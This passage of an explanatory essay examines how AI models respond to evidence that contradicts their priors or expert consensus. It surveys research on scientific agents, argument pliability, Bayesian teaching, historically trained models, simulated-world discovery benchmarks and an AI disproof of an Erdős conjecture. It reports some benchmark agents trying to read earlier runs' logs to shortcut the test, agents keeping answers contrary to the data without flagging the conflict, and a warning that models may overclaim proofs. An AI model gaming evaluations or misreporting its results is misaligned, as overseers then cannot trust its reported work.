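The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a run as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. It labelled 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* The agent ignored evidence at least once in 68% of these runs and made a claim it never tested in 53%. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in just 26% it revised one because a result had refuted it. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, who led the work with Kevin Jablonka, told Science News that even with clear contrary evidence, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan."

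The 26% is a share of all labelled runs, including any in which no result contradicted the agent, so agents did not necessarily keep a refuted hypothesis in the other 74%. Agents ignored evidence more often in the procedural tasks (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%), but an unused result may do no harm in a routine procedure. The 60% is more worrying because hypothesis-driven tasks can't be solved reliably without using the results.

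The labels also depend on what the agent writes down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent told only to plan its work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to more hypotheses, without ever stating a belief and updating it. When a protocol required the agent to tie each change of belief to a piece of evidence, it completed the full cycle, including updating its beliefs. Ríos-García and colleagues are pessimistic about such fixes because the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the AI model's reasoning ability. But neither of the two general-purpose scaffolds they compared was designed to make agents record their beliefs.

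People also don't naturally ask what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes asking this as a habit that scientists acquire through years of training.

### Data that contradict the textbook

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. In one altered version of each dataset, they removed the evidence for the correct answer. In another, they reversed it, for instance by moving a gene's activity from one cell type to another, so that the data supported a different answer.

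Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the original questions correctly. They also answered 83% correctly with no data, so they could have relied on published biology for most of their answers. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Two GPT-5.6 models behaved similarly. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed it was missing but still gave it as the answer, calling it "the only option left".

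Keeping the original answer can be good Bayesian reasoning. If one dataset contradicts decades of research on a gene, a labelling mistake in the dataset is more likely than a mistake in all that research. But a careful scientist would mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer did not. The agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells, only 67% of the time, even though prior research gives little reason to distrust such data.

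Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Without data, the agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With the original data, their accuracy hardly changed. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could therefore analyze the data, but what they already knew about the genes seems to have kept them from acting on it, a failure that an ordinary accuracy score would not show.

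The agents' response to missing evidence is harder to judge. In only 35% of those runs, they said that the question could not be answered from the data, and they usually gave the original answer anyway. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a person who has to pick an option will also pick the most likely one. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit that agents earned for the original answer.

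### Withdrawn support

If a journal retracts one of ten trials of a drug, the other nine may still show that the drug works. A good reasoner therefore checks the remaining evidence before changing its mind. Earlier experiments tried to remove retracted claims from a model's weights. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) instead withdrew supporting evidence within a conversation.

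In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

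Ten open models all but always gave the right first answer. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Park and colleagues trained five of the models further on this task, with these results:

| Model | Right when answer should change | Right when answer should stay | Right when answer should stay, after training |
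|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 29.2% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0% | 17.1% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.8% | 61.7% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9% | 75.2% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8% | 91.1% | 98.8% |

A model that always switched to the best remaining candidate would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, and Qwen3-14B came close to that. In some written answers, the model seems to drop the candidate who lost priority and compare only the other two. This treats the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B. The conversation may encourage this mistake, since people who withdraw a statement and repeat their question often expect a new answer.

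The tendency to switch varies by task. In bAbI, a set of simple stories that require the model to track changing facts, the ten models did slightly better when the answer should stay the same (64.5%) than when it should change (56.4%). On two sets of logic problems, they did worse when the answer should stay the same, though their initial answers to those problems were often wrong.

Letting the models write a short explanation first raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 points on average across the four datasets. Training was far more effective on the task itself, as the table shows, but models trained on the candidate task improved by only 2 to 6 points on the other three datasets in cases where the answer should stay the same. They may have learned to handle that task without gaining much general skill in checking the remaining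 evidence.

### Open-mindedness and pliability

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how much arguments change models' positions on 107 controversial issues, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They took about a thousand arguments from ProCon, an Encyclopedia Britannica website that presents both sides of public debates. Each model gave its position with no arguments, with arguments for only one side, with three for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for both.

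The arguments often had a large effect on the models' answers. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always favored removal when given arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given arguments against it. Llama 3.1 405B always took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when given only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favor reduced the share of negative answers to 6.7%.

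Triedman and Shmatikov call this open-mindedness, but they decline to say whether more of it is better, and they warn that anyone who controls a model's sources could use it to manipulate opinion. Their score makes it hard to tell a fair-minded model from an easily led one. It counts only cases where the model's usual position flips, and it gives a flip three times as much weight when the model is given equal numbers of arguments for each side as when the arguments are one-sided. Equally numerous arguments can differ in strength, so some of these flips may be sensible. But a model that changes its position when given balanced arguments is at least as likely to be unstable as open-minded.

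The martingale property can't show whether a model weighs evidence, because a model can satisfy it while agreeing with whatever it reads. Haiku did this with arguments about statues. If we treat the share of its answers favoring one side as its confidence in that side, and suppose it was equally likely to see either set of arguments, its average belief afterward is (100% + 2.8%) ÷ 2, or about 51%, which is almost exactly where it started.

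A better question is how much the arguments should have moved the model. On issues like these, someone can write a persuasive page for either side, so receiving one is little evidence that its side is right (a likelihood ratio near 1). The models had probably also trained on many of the same arguments, which should not count twice. By this standard, swings as large as Haiku's look more like pliability than a sound response to evidence. To confirm that, researchers would have to vary the quality of the arguments while keeping the side the same, and test whether the models respond to the difference. Many of the issues also depend on values, so no experiment could show which position is right.

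### Reasoning that fits a stance

Reasoning before answering can correct a model's first impression only if the model doesn't use it just to defend that impression. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) offers evidence that models sometimes do use reasoning this way. Lu, Song and Wang recorded the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B as it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found one main direction in that activity that tracked whether the model agreed. The same direction tracked whether the model judged simple factual claims to be true, such as that "a" comes before "b".

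The team then pushed the model's activity along this direction, toward agreement or disagreement, while it reasoned and answered, and its arguments changed to match. When they pushed it to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed the differences between the animals when pushed toward "no" and their shared classification when pushed toward "yes". Stronger pushes produced more of these coherent but false arguments in all eight models tested, and the effect was no smaller in larger models.

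This shows that models can write reasoning to fit a stance imposed from outside, but not that they normally settle on a stance first and then defend it. The push also acted on the model's activity while it wrote its reasoning, so it may have distorted the reasoning directly, without the model first committing to an answer. Sometimes the reasoning stayed correct while the final answer contradicted it, which would be unexpected if the model were writing its reasoning to defend that answer.

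Researchers could test the stronger claim by measuring the model's position along this direction before it begins to reason, without pushing the model along it, and checking how well that position predicts its conclusion. Other results suggest that the claim is partly right. He and colleagues found that early beliefs predict later ones more than they should. But written reasoning also changes answers for the better, as it did in the candidate task.

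### Training models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

Researchers at Google and elsewhere have tried to teach models to update properly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in features such as price and duration, recommends one, and learns which the user chose. It never sees the user's preferences, so it has to infer them from the choices.

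With only 624 possible sets of preferences, a simple program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This "Bayesian Assistant" starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. If a user picks a slow, cheap flight over a fast, expensive one, the program raises the probability of every set of preferences that fits the choice and lowers the rest. After five rounds, it picked the user's preferred flight 81% of the time, compared with 47% for human participants and 33% for guessing. Gemma 2 9B did not improve with more rounds, scoring 37% after both the first and the fifth.

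Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two different ways. In Bayesian teaching, a model learns to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. In oracle teaching, it learns to copy an assistant that knows the user's preferences and is always right. The table gives accuracy after the fifth round:

| Model | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
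|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant was a better teacher than the oracle, even though it made mistakes and the oracle made none. This is probably because a model can't work out the oracle's early answers from the conversation. Before the user has chosen anything, there is no evidence of which flight they want, so the model can only learn to sound certain. The Bayesian Assistant's answers always follow from the evidence so far, so the model can learn how to get from the evidence to the answer.

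Some of this skill carried over to tasks the models had not trained on. Gemma's accuracy on hotels was 66% after Bayesian teaching and 37% without it. On a shopping task with real products, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write, its accuracy was 73% with the teaching and 54% without. Training directly on shopping still worked better. With 500 real people choosing flights, the untrained models began well because most people want cheap flights, but only the trained models improved as they saw more choices.

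Van Steenkiste and Linzen, two of the researchers, suggest in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". The transfer to shopping partly supports this, but every task involved inferring someone's preferences from their choices, and the models never had to decide whether evidence was sound. The experiments also don't show whether the method would help larger models or those trained to reason at length.

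The flight task also gives a model little reason to resist the evidence, because the model has no established belief about an invented traveler. Zhang and Li's agents did have strong beliefs about the genes. Bayesian teaching might also help agents like these, but only if the training included cases where good evidence contradicts what the model already believes.

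## Questions whose answers are absent from the training text

A model trained only on text from before a discovery has no expert answer to repeat. If it makes the discovery, it can't have done so by deferring to experts, because deferring would have led it to the old answer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed such a test, known as the Einstein test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes his question as whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

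### What passing and failing would show

General relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, which almost every physicist accepted in 1911. A model that reached general relativity from the text of the time would have gone against the consensus without help. To pass, it would also have to recognize that the theory was good. If it wrote 1,000 theories of gravity and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have supplied the judgment, along with about 10 bits of information (the answers to 10 yes-or-no questions). Einstein had his own reason to trust his equations, because in November 1915 he showed that they accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had never explained.

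The cutoff date also matters. In 1907, Einstein realized that a person in free fall feels no gravity, so gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He included the idea in a review article he wrote that year, and in 1911 used it to predict that gravity bends light. If a model were trained on everything in print by the end of 1911, its training text could therefore include the first steps of the answer, at least in German. A cutoff of 1906 would make the test harder and the result clearer.

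Failure would be hard to interpret, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. The model might have deferred to Newton, or it might have been unable to do the mathematics. Researchers could tell which by giving help in stages. They would first check that the model can solve ordinary physics problems of the period, then give it Einstein's assumptions and ask for the equations. If the model succeeds only after being told to disregard Newton's theory, conformity probably held it back, but if it still fails, it lacks the ability.

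### Models trained only on old text

The historical models that researchers have described so far are far too weak for the Einstein test. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one called TypewriterLM and compared it with others, including talkie, which Levine and colleagues made, and Michael Hla's GPT-1900. They used ARC, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science on which guessing scores about 25%, and also measured how many historical events from before its cutoff each model's chat version could date and describe:

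| Model | Text up to | Weights | Tokens of text | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4% on the easy questions and 51.6% on the hard ones. Part of the gap between Qwen and TypewriterLM comes from unfamiliar language. Luo and colleagues also tested both models on choosing the most sensible continuation of a story. When they rewrote those questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen's fell from 66% to 54%. But a model that does no better than guessing on hard school science questions would fail to work out general relativity even if it weighed the evidence independently of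 expert consensus.

Hla gave GPT-1900 an easier task than the Einstein test. He trained it further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning on problems in which it has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics can't explain certain observations. These include the glow of hot objects, radioactive decay, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, however bright the light is. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, this version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. Hla chose the point in training at which the score peaked, so the figure is probably somewhat inflated.

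This training resembles showing a 1984 model the evidence for ulcer bacteria, but it has a weakness. If the old physics is wrong in every problem, a model can earn reward by learning to always reject it. Real anomalies don't always refute a theory. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. A discerning model would have kept Newton's theory in the first case and at least begun to doubt it in the second, so the training problems should include both kinds of anomaly.

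Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie could learn something entirely new to it. They showed it a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others, with 100 attempts at each. It solved far fewer problems than a model trained on web text, and its correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. For example, given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest this shows some understanding of inverse functions.

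They also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The two did similarly well on language and numbers, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans may explain some of the rest, because a model learns only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones. A twin would be a useful control in the Einstein test. If the twin couldn't work through the derivation of general relativity after reading about it, the historical model's failure would be little evidence of conformity.

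More text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Current models train on more than ten times as much. Unless researchers find ways for models to learn more from less text, a historical model may never be as capable as the models now solving research problems.

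### How later knowledge leaks in

A pass would mean little if the answer was in the model's training text. An early version of talkie was trained on text that was supposed to end in 1930, but when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed. The current version still has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

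Some leaks come from misdated books, or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM's training text to library catalogs that date a journal by its first issue. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably came from later volumes of the Journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 probably came from a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. Transcription can also add modern facts. Levine and colleagues found that newer software, which uses AI to read scanned pages, makes fewer errors but sometimes invents text containing modern information.

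Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and after this training one early version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. A modern model wrote the answers used to train GPT-1900 to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influences out by accepting only training answers whose words, apart from common ones such as "the", appeared in a source passage from before 1913, but a modern model still wrote many of the questions.

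Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by asking the models about historical events from after their cutoffs. TypewriterLM correctly dated and described at most 0.1% of them, or about one in 1,168. But it could do the same for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and if a model can't recall most of what it was meant to learn, the test will also miss most of its leaks. The test recorded a rate of 0.0% for talkie, even though its makers know that it leaks.

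Small leaks matter more for the Einstein test than for most uses of these models. One millionth of TypewriterLM's text is 54,000 tokens, enough for a short popular book on relativity. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims of new discoveries by language models can't be properly tested when nobody can search the training text. Historical models with public text, such as TypewriterLM, largely meet this objection because skeptics can search the text for the answer, though they can't easily find every paraphrase or hint.

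### A model trained on geocentric astronomy

In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) ran a smaller experiment on the Copernican case. He trained a model with 110 million weights on 2,851 general books, after filtering out references to modern astronomy. He then trained it further on pre-Copernican astronomy, including Ptolemy and Aristotle. He gave each version 112 sentence openings, such as "When Mars, Jupiter, or Saturn seem to reverse their course for a time", and sampled 15 continuations of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the continuations.

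A moving Earth appeared in 8.3% of the model's continuations before the astronomy training and 5.7% after it. One continuation included the phrase "the whole earth moves on its axis", but the rest of the passage made little sense. About 94% of the output was only partly coherent. The training didn't make the model more geocentric either. Clearly geocentric continuations fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, while ambiguous ones rose from 41% to 55% and phrases such as "it would seem" became more common.

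These figures aren't evidence that the model reasoned its way toward Copernicus. It mentioned a moving Earth more often before it was trained on any ancient astronomy than afterward, so the phrases probably came from the general books, some of which were fairly recent. The idea also appears in the ancient texts. Aristotle and Ptolemy discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it, and a model can repeat the idea without the rejection. De Bernardis says that a model this small can't sustain an explanation over several sentences, so the results don't show what a larger one would do.

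He also trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained on modern astronomy, on the same ancient texts. The share of its answers that used premodern explanations roughly doubled, to 65%, and the share that were geocentric rose from 8% to 16%. But about 24% of the answers with premodern explanations were geocentric both before and after this training. The model had mostly learned to write like an ancient astronomer, and sometimes also gave the ancient conclusion.

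### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

If small models fail for lack of ability, larger ones might succeed. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that language models would still fail. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity as his example, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People reach new conclusions by induction (generalizing from many cases), deduction (working out what premises imply) or abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising).
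2. Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data.
3. He could not have reached it by deduction alone, because deduction needs premises, and the new premises were the discovery.
4. He found them by abduction, when he imagined what an observer would feel while falling or inside an accelerating elevator.
5. Language models have no physical experience to imagine with, only text.
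6. So they can't make the jump to new premises, though they might derive the theory from premises that someone gave them.

The second premise understates the evidence Einstein had. In Newton's theory, an object's gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it, and its inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate. Nothing in the theory requires the two masses to be equal, but experiments had shown that they were, to about one part in a billion. Such a close match would be an extraordinary coincidence if the two were unrelated, but is certain if gravity and acceleration are equivalent. By Bayes' rule, the match was very strong evidence for some deep connection, and it was in print long before 1907. A reader looking only for failed predictions would miss this evidence, because Newton's theory correctly predicted how bodies fall.

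Newton's gravity also acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy agrees that a model might find a contradiction like this by searching the literature, but says finding an error differs from knowing how to fix it. That is fair, though it means less of the discovery depends on the jump.

Premises 4 and 5 support the conclusion only if imagining a sensation is the only way to reach the equivalence principle. Einstein's account of his own thinking shows that it was one way. Someone who treated the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a clue might reach the same principle without picturing an elevator. Many current models also train on images and video, which may supply some of the physical grounding that Zahavy wants. He proposes models that simulate a physical world and can act in it.

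Zahavy counts the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, as a test of abduction, so he can't claim that all abduction is beyond language models. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) introduce a test of language models' ability to perform abduction and describe that ability as poorly understood.

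### Invented worlds with hidden laws

Researchers can avoid both historical text and leaks from it by inventing the laws of nature. ARIA, a British research funding agency, did this with five simulated worlds, covering cause and effect, chemistry, ecology, genetics and physics. Each world has about five hidden rules that produce results unlike those on Earth, according to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). An agent called Albert has up to 24 hours to discover the rules with three to six simulated instruments. It proposes hypotheses, chooses one to test, runs the experiment and repeats these steps until it submits a theory.

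GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the world of cause and effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal rules but only two of the chemical ones. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and there were some rules that no model found. Scores rose a good deal between models released only months apart.

The scoring is generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result, so a model that finds every rule in 40% of its runs has a 78% chance of doing so at least once in three. The score also doesn't penalize false rules. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) acknowledge in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* that a model that finds three rules and invents two gets the same score as one that finds three and stops. The score is therefore a better measure of how well a model discovers rules than of how well it judges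 which ones to believe.

Leaks occurred even here, when some agents in early runs tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha point out that looking for the logs was reasonable because they were relevant evidence, but it turned a test of discovery into a test of looking things up. They then isolated the runs from one another.

The results are evidence against the view that models can only restate rules they have read, since the designers chose laws that would mislead anyone relying on ordinary science. They provide less evidence about how models treat consensus, because these worlds have no experts to disagree with. The agents that ignored contrary results in the gene experiments could rely on decades of published biology. A closer comparison would give Albert a textbook by imaginary experts that gets one law of its world wrong,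 and test whether its experiments lead it to correct the book.

### An Erdős conjecture that most experts believed

Mathematics provides real divergent cases. The conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted in May 2026 concerns *n* points in a plane, and asks how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs if neighboring points are one unit apart, but choosing another distance does better. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the grid shrinks until that distance is 1, there are about 8*n* pairs. In 1946, Paul Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways to reach

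*n*^(1 + *C* ÷ log log *n*)

pairs, for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward 0 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the exponent must always approach 1.

The conjecture had wide support. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplify the model's proof and comment on it. Noga Alon calls the conjecture the common belief and thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom notes that Erdős consistently believed the conjecture, although Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, says it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

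The experts had reasons to believe the conjecture. According to OpenAI (2026), other researchers had proved that it holds for most alternative ways of measuring distance. Gowers was impressed that the conjecture implies another of Erdős's conjectures, about how few different distances *n* points can have, which mathematicians had since essentially proved. But a true consequence supports a claim only to the extent that the consequence would have been surprising if the claim were false.

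Nobody had improved on Erdős's construction in 80 years, and Bloom has no doubt that Erdős himself took encouragement from this as the decades went by. How strongly it supports the conjecture depends on how hard people looked for a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, they are certain to find none. If it is false and many mathematicians look, they might have a 90% chance of finding one, so finding none has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 in favor of the conjecture. If hardly anyone looks, the chance might be 10%, and the ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. Bloom says that most of the effort probably went into proving the conjecture. The lack of an improvement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, and the consensus helped keep it weak by steering effort toward a proof.

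A few people did look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman tried to build one from more general number systems and made no progress. Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Will Sawin explains that attempts to generalize the grid were discouraging because the obvious approach, replacing the Gaussian integers with one larger number system, gives exactly Erdős's result again.

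The model's construction instead uses an endless series of larger and larger systems while keeping the set of primes fixed. In the simplified version, a system of size *f* gives at most *A*^*f* points, and the average point has at least *g*^*f* others at distance 1, where *A* and *g* are constants greater than 1. The average number of partners is then at least

*n*^(log *g* ÷ log *A*)

This is a fixed power of *n*, so the exponent for the number of pairs stays above 1 and the conjecture is false. Sawin showed that the exponent can be at least 1.014. The extra factor, *n*^0.014, doesn't reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody would have guessed it from drawings of small arrangements.

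### How the model found the counterexample

OpenAI says that it was testing the system, a general-purpose reasoning model, on a collection of Erdős problems, and that the system had no special training in mathematics and no software to guide its search. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing. Arul Shankar, who read the chain of thought, says that most of it tries to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through many ideas from different areas until it reached the crucial one, which it worked through methodically. At one point it reasoned that the best arrangements might involve enormously complicated numbers and wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

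The wording of the question matters because asking for a disproof would have meant telling the model to ignore the consensus. Ngo (2026), in *OpenAI chatbot solves 80-year-old math problem, drawing praise from experts*, reports that two OpenAI researchers asked whether the conjecture was correct, which doesn't suggest either answer. But OpenAI has not published the exact prompts, according to the newsletter Natural 20, and the public chain of thought is an abridged version that a model rewrote.

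Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint here is to look for a counterexample. It takes one bit to write down, but Gowers argues that it should count as more because it is surprising. If an expert gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, learning that it is false provides log₂(1 ÷ 0.05), or about 4.3 bits. Later hints would be to generalize Erdős's grid and to try ever larger number systems. Gowers suspects the full list would be fairly short.

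Melanie Matchett Wood believes the mathematicians who commented on the proof could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. If she is right, specialization and belief in the conjecture delayed the discovery more than its technical difficulty did.

The model may still have shared the experts' belief. A mathematician who spends months on an idea with a 5% chance of success usually loses those months. A model loses little by spending hours on it, as Gowers also observes, so it can reasonably look for a counterexample while thinking that there probably isn't one. The result therefore shows that the model searched despite the consensus, but not that it had already judged the consensus wrong.

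A second system later reached a similar construction. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration. This makes it less likely that the first result was a lucky guess, though the second system's developers already knew the conjecture was false when they chose the problem.

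The training text lacked the answer but contained most of the ideas needed to reach it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming." Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Both descriptions fit, because the model combined known number theory with a geometric problem that few number theorists had studied. The small models trained on simulated experts did worst at this kind of generalization.

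### Whether a checker frees a model from consensus

A mathematical proof can persuade people who expected the opposite. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check one such proof, and he says it did not take him long to convince himself that it was correct. Barry Marshall could not prove mathematically that bacteria cause ulcers, and had to infect himself to make his case. Checking can also help during an AI system's training, when reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of accepted ones.

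It did not help in the same way during the discovery itself. By OpenAI's account, the model had no outside program to check which of its ideas were working, so it had to judge its own argument. Albert got evidence about each hypothesis from its experiments, but nobody told it whether its theory was correct before it submitted one. Models can evidently discover some things without a final check, at least when they can reason precisely or run experiments easily.

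Easy checking isn't enough by itself for AI to speed up discovery. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the pace of discovery in several fields. *How much has discovery accelerated?* finds a sharp rise in reported software vulnerabilities and a probable acceleration in mathematics, but no clear acceleration in improving algorithms, even though algorithms are easy to check. For instance, a third party tests each new build of the chess program Stockfish in 20,000 games against a fixed opponent, and the program has kept improving at about its old rate. METR suggests several possible reasons for such differences, including spending on AI in each field, how hard the problems are for models, and whether companies keep their discoveries secret.

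By the time METR wrote, AI had also solved three problems from well-known lists of open questions, each time by finding a counterexample or constructing an object that nobody had been sure existed. Gowers thinks AI may have a particular advantage on such problems, since trying many things can produce a counterexample.

Outside mathematics and software, checking an answer can take years. Einstein's prediction about starlight wasn't tested until an eclipse in 1919, and a claim about diet and heart disease may need a decade-long trial. METR observes that peers usually judge physicists, chemists and biologists on the quality of their work, because no single number measures it. This makes the apparent gap in performance between checkable and open-ended tasks hard to interpret. Models may really be worse at open-ended questions, where training feedback is less reliable. But expert graders could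 also mark some of a model's successes as failures, as happens with a flawed answer key.

The opposite mistake is also likely. Wood warns that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that a celebrated success doesn't show how many times a model wrongly claimed a proof. Someone can eventually find the error in a mathematical proof, but people judging an open-ended question may have nothing to go on except a persuasive argument against the consensus.

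## Questions on which experts disagree

On some questions experts give several answers, so a model cannot simply defer to them. It could adopt the most popular answer, but whether that helps the user depends on why the experts disagree.

Sometimes part of the public disagrees with a conclusion that specialists share. For example, some people deny that secondhand smoke harms anyone, although doctors have strong evidence that it causes lung cancer. A model should state that conclusion plainly and give the evidence for it. It can also explain why some people doubt it, but the number of doubters is hardly evidence against it.

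On other questions, experts have plenty of evidence but still disagree, because the results seem to conflict or because each side interprets them differently. For example, physicists have argued for about 40 years over how certain copper compounds carry electricity without resistance. On such questions, a model should describe the leading theories, the evidence for each, and what result would help decide between them. It should also make clear which theories are incompatible, which the fringe version of GPT-5.1 that Collins and colleagues built failed to do.

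Experts may also disagree because nobody has much evidence. Cochrane's reviewers, for example, once called for large trials to find out whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Doctors' opinions were based on little evidence, so counting them would have been of little use. A model should have said that nobody knew yet. It might reasonably give the claim about antibiotics and some theory of the copper compounds a 50% chance each. But one large trial should usually change its estimate for the antibiotics more than one more experiment changes its estimate for the theory.

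People can agree about the facts but disagree about what matters. Engineers can estimate how much banning cars from a city center would clean the air and lengthen journeys, but their expertise doesn't determine how many minutes of travel cleaner air is worth. A comment in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recommends that models explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of presenting "both sides". A model could then state which policy follows if the user cares most about health and which follows if convenience matters most.

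A model can't sort questions into these groups just by counting experts. In 1984, the cause of ulcers looked settled, but the few doubters had good evidence. Conversely, industries sometimes pay for research that makes a settled question look open. To tell these situations apart, a model has to examine the dissenters' evidence.

### False balance and false certainty

False balance means presenting competing positions as more evenly supported than the evidence warrants, and false certainty means presenting a claim as more settled than the evidence warrants.

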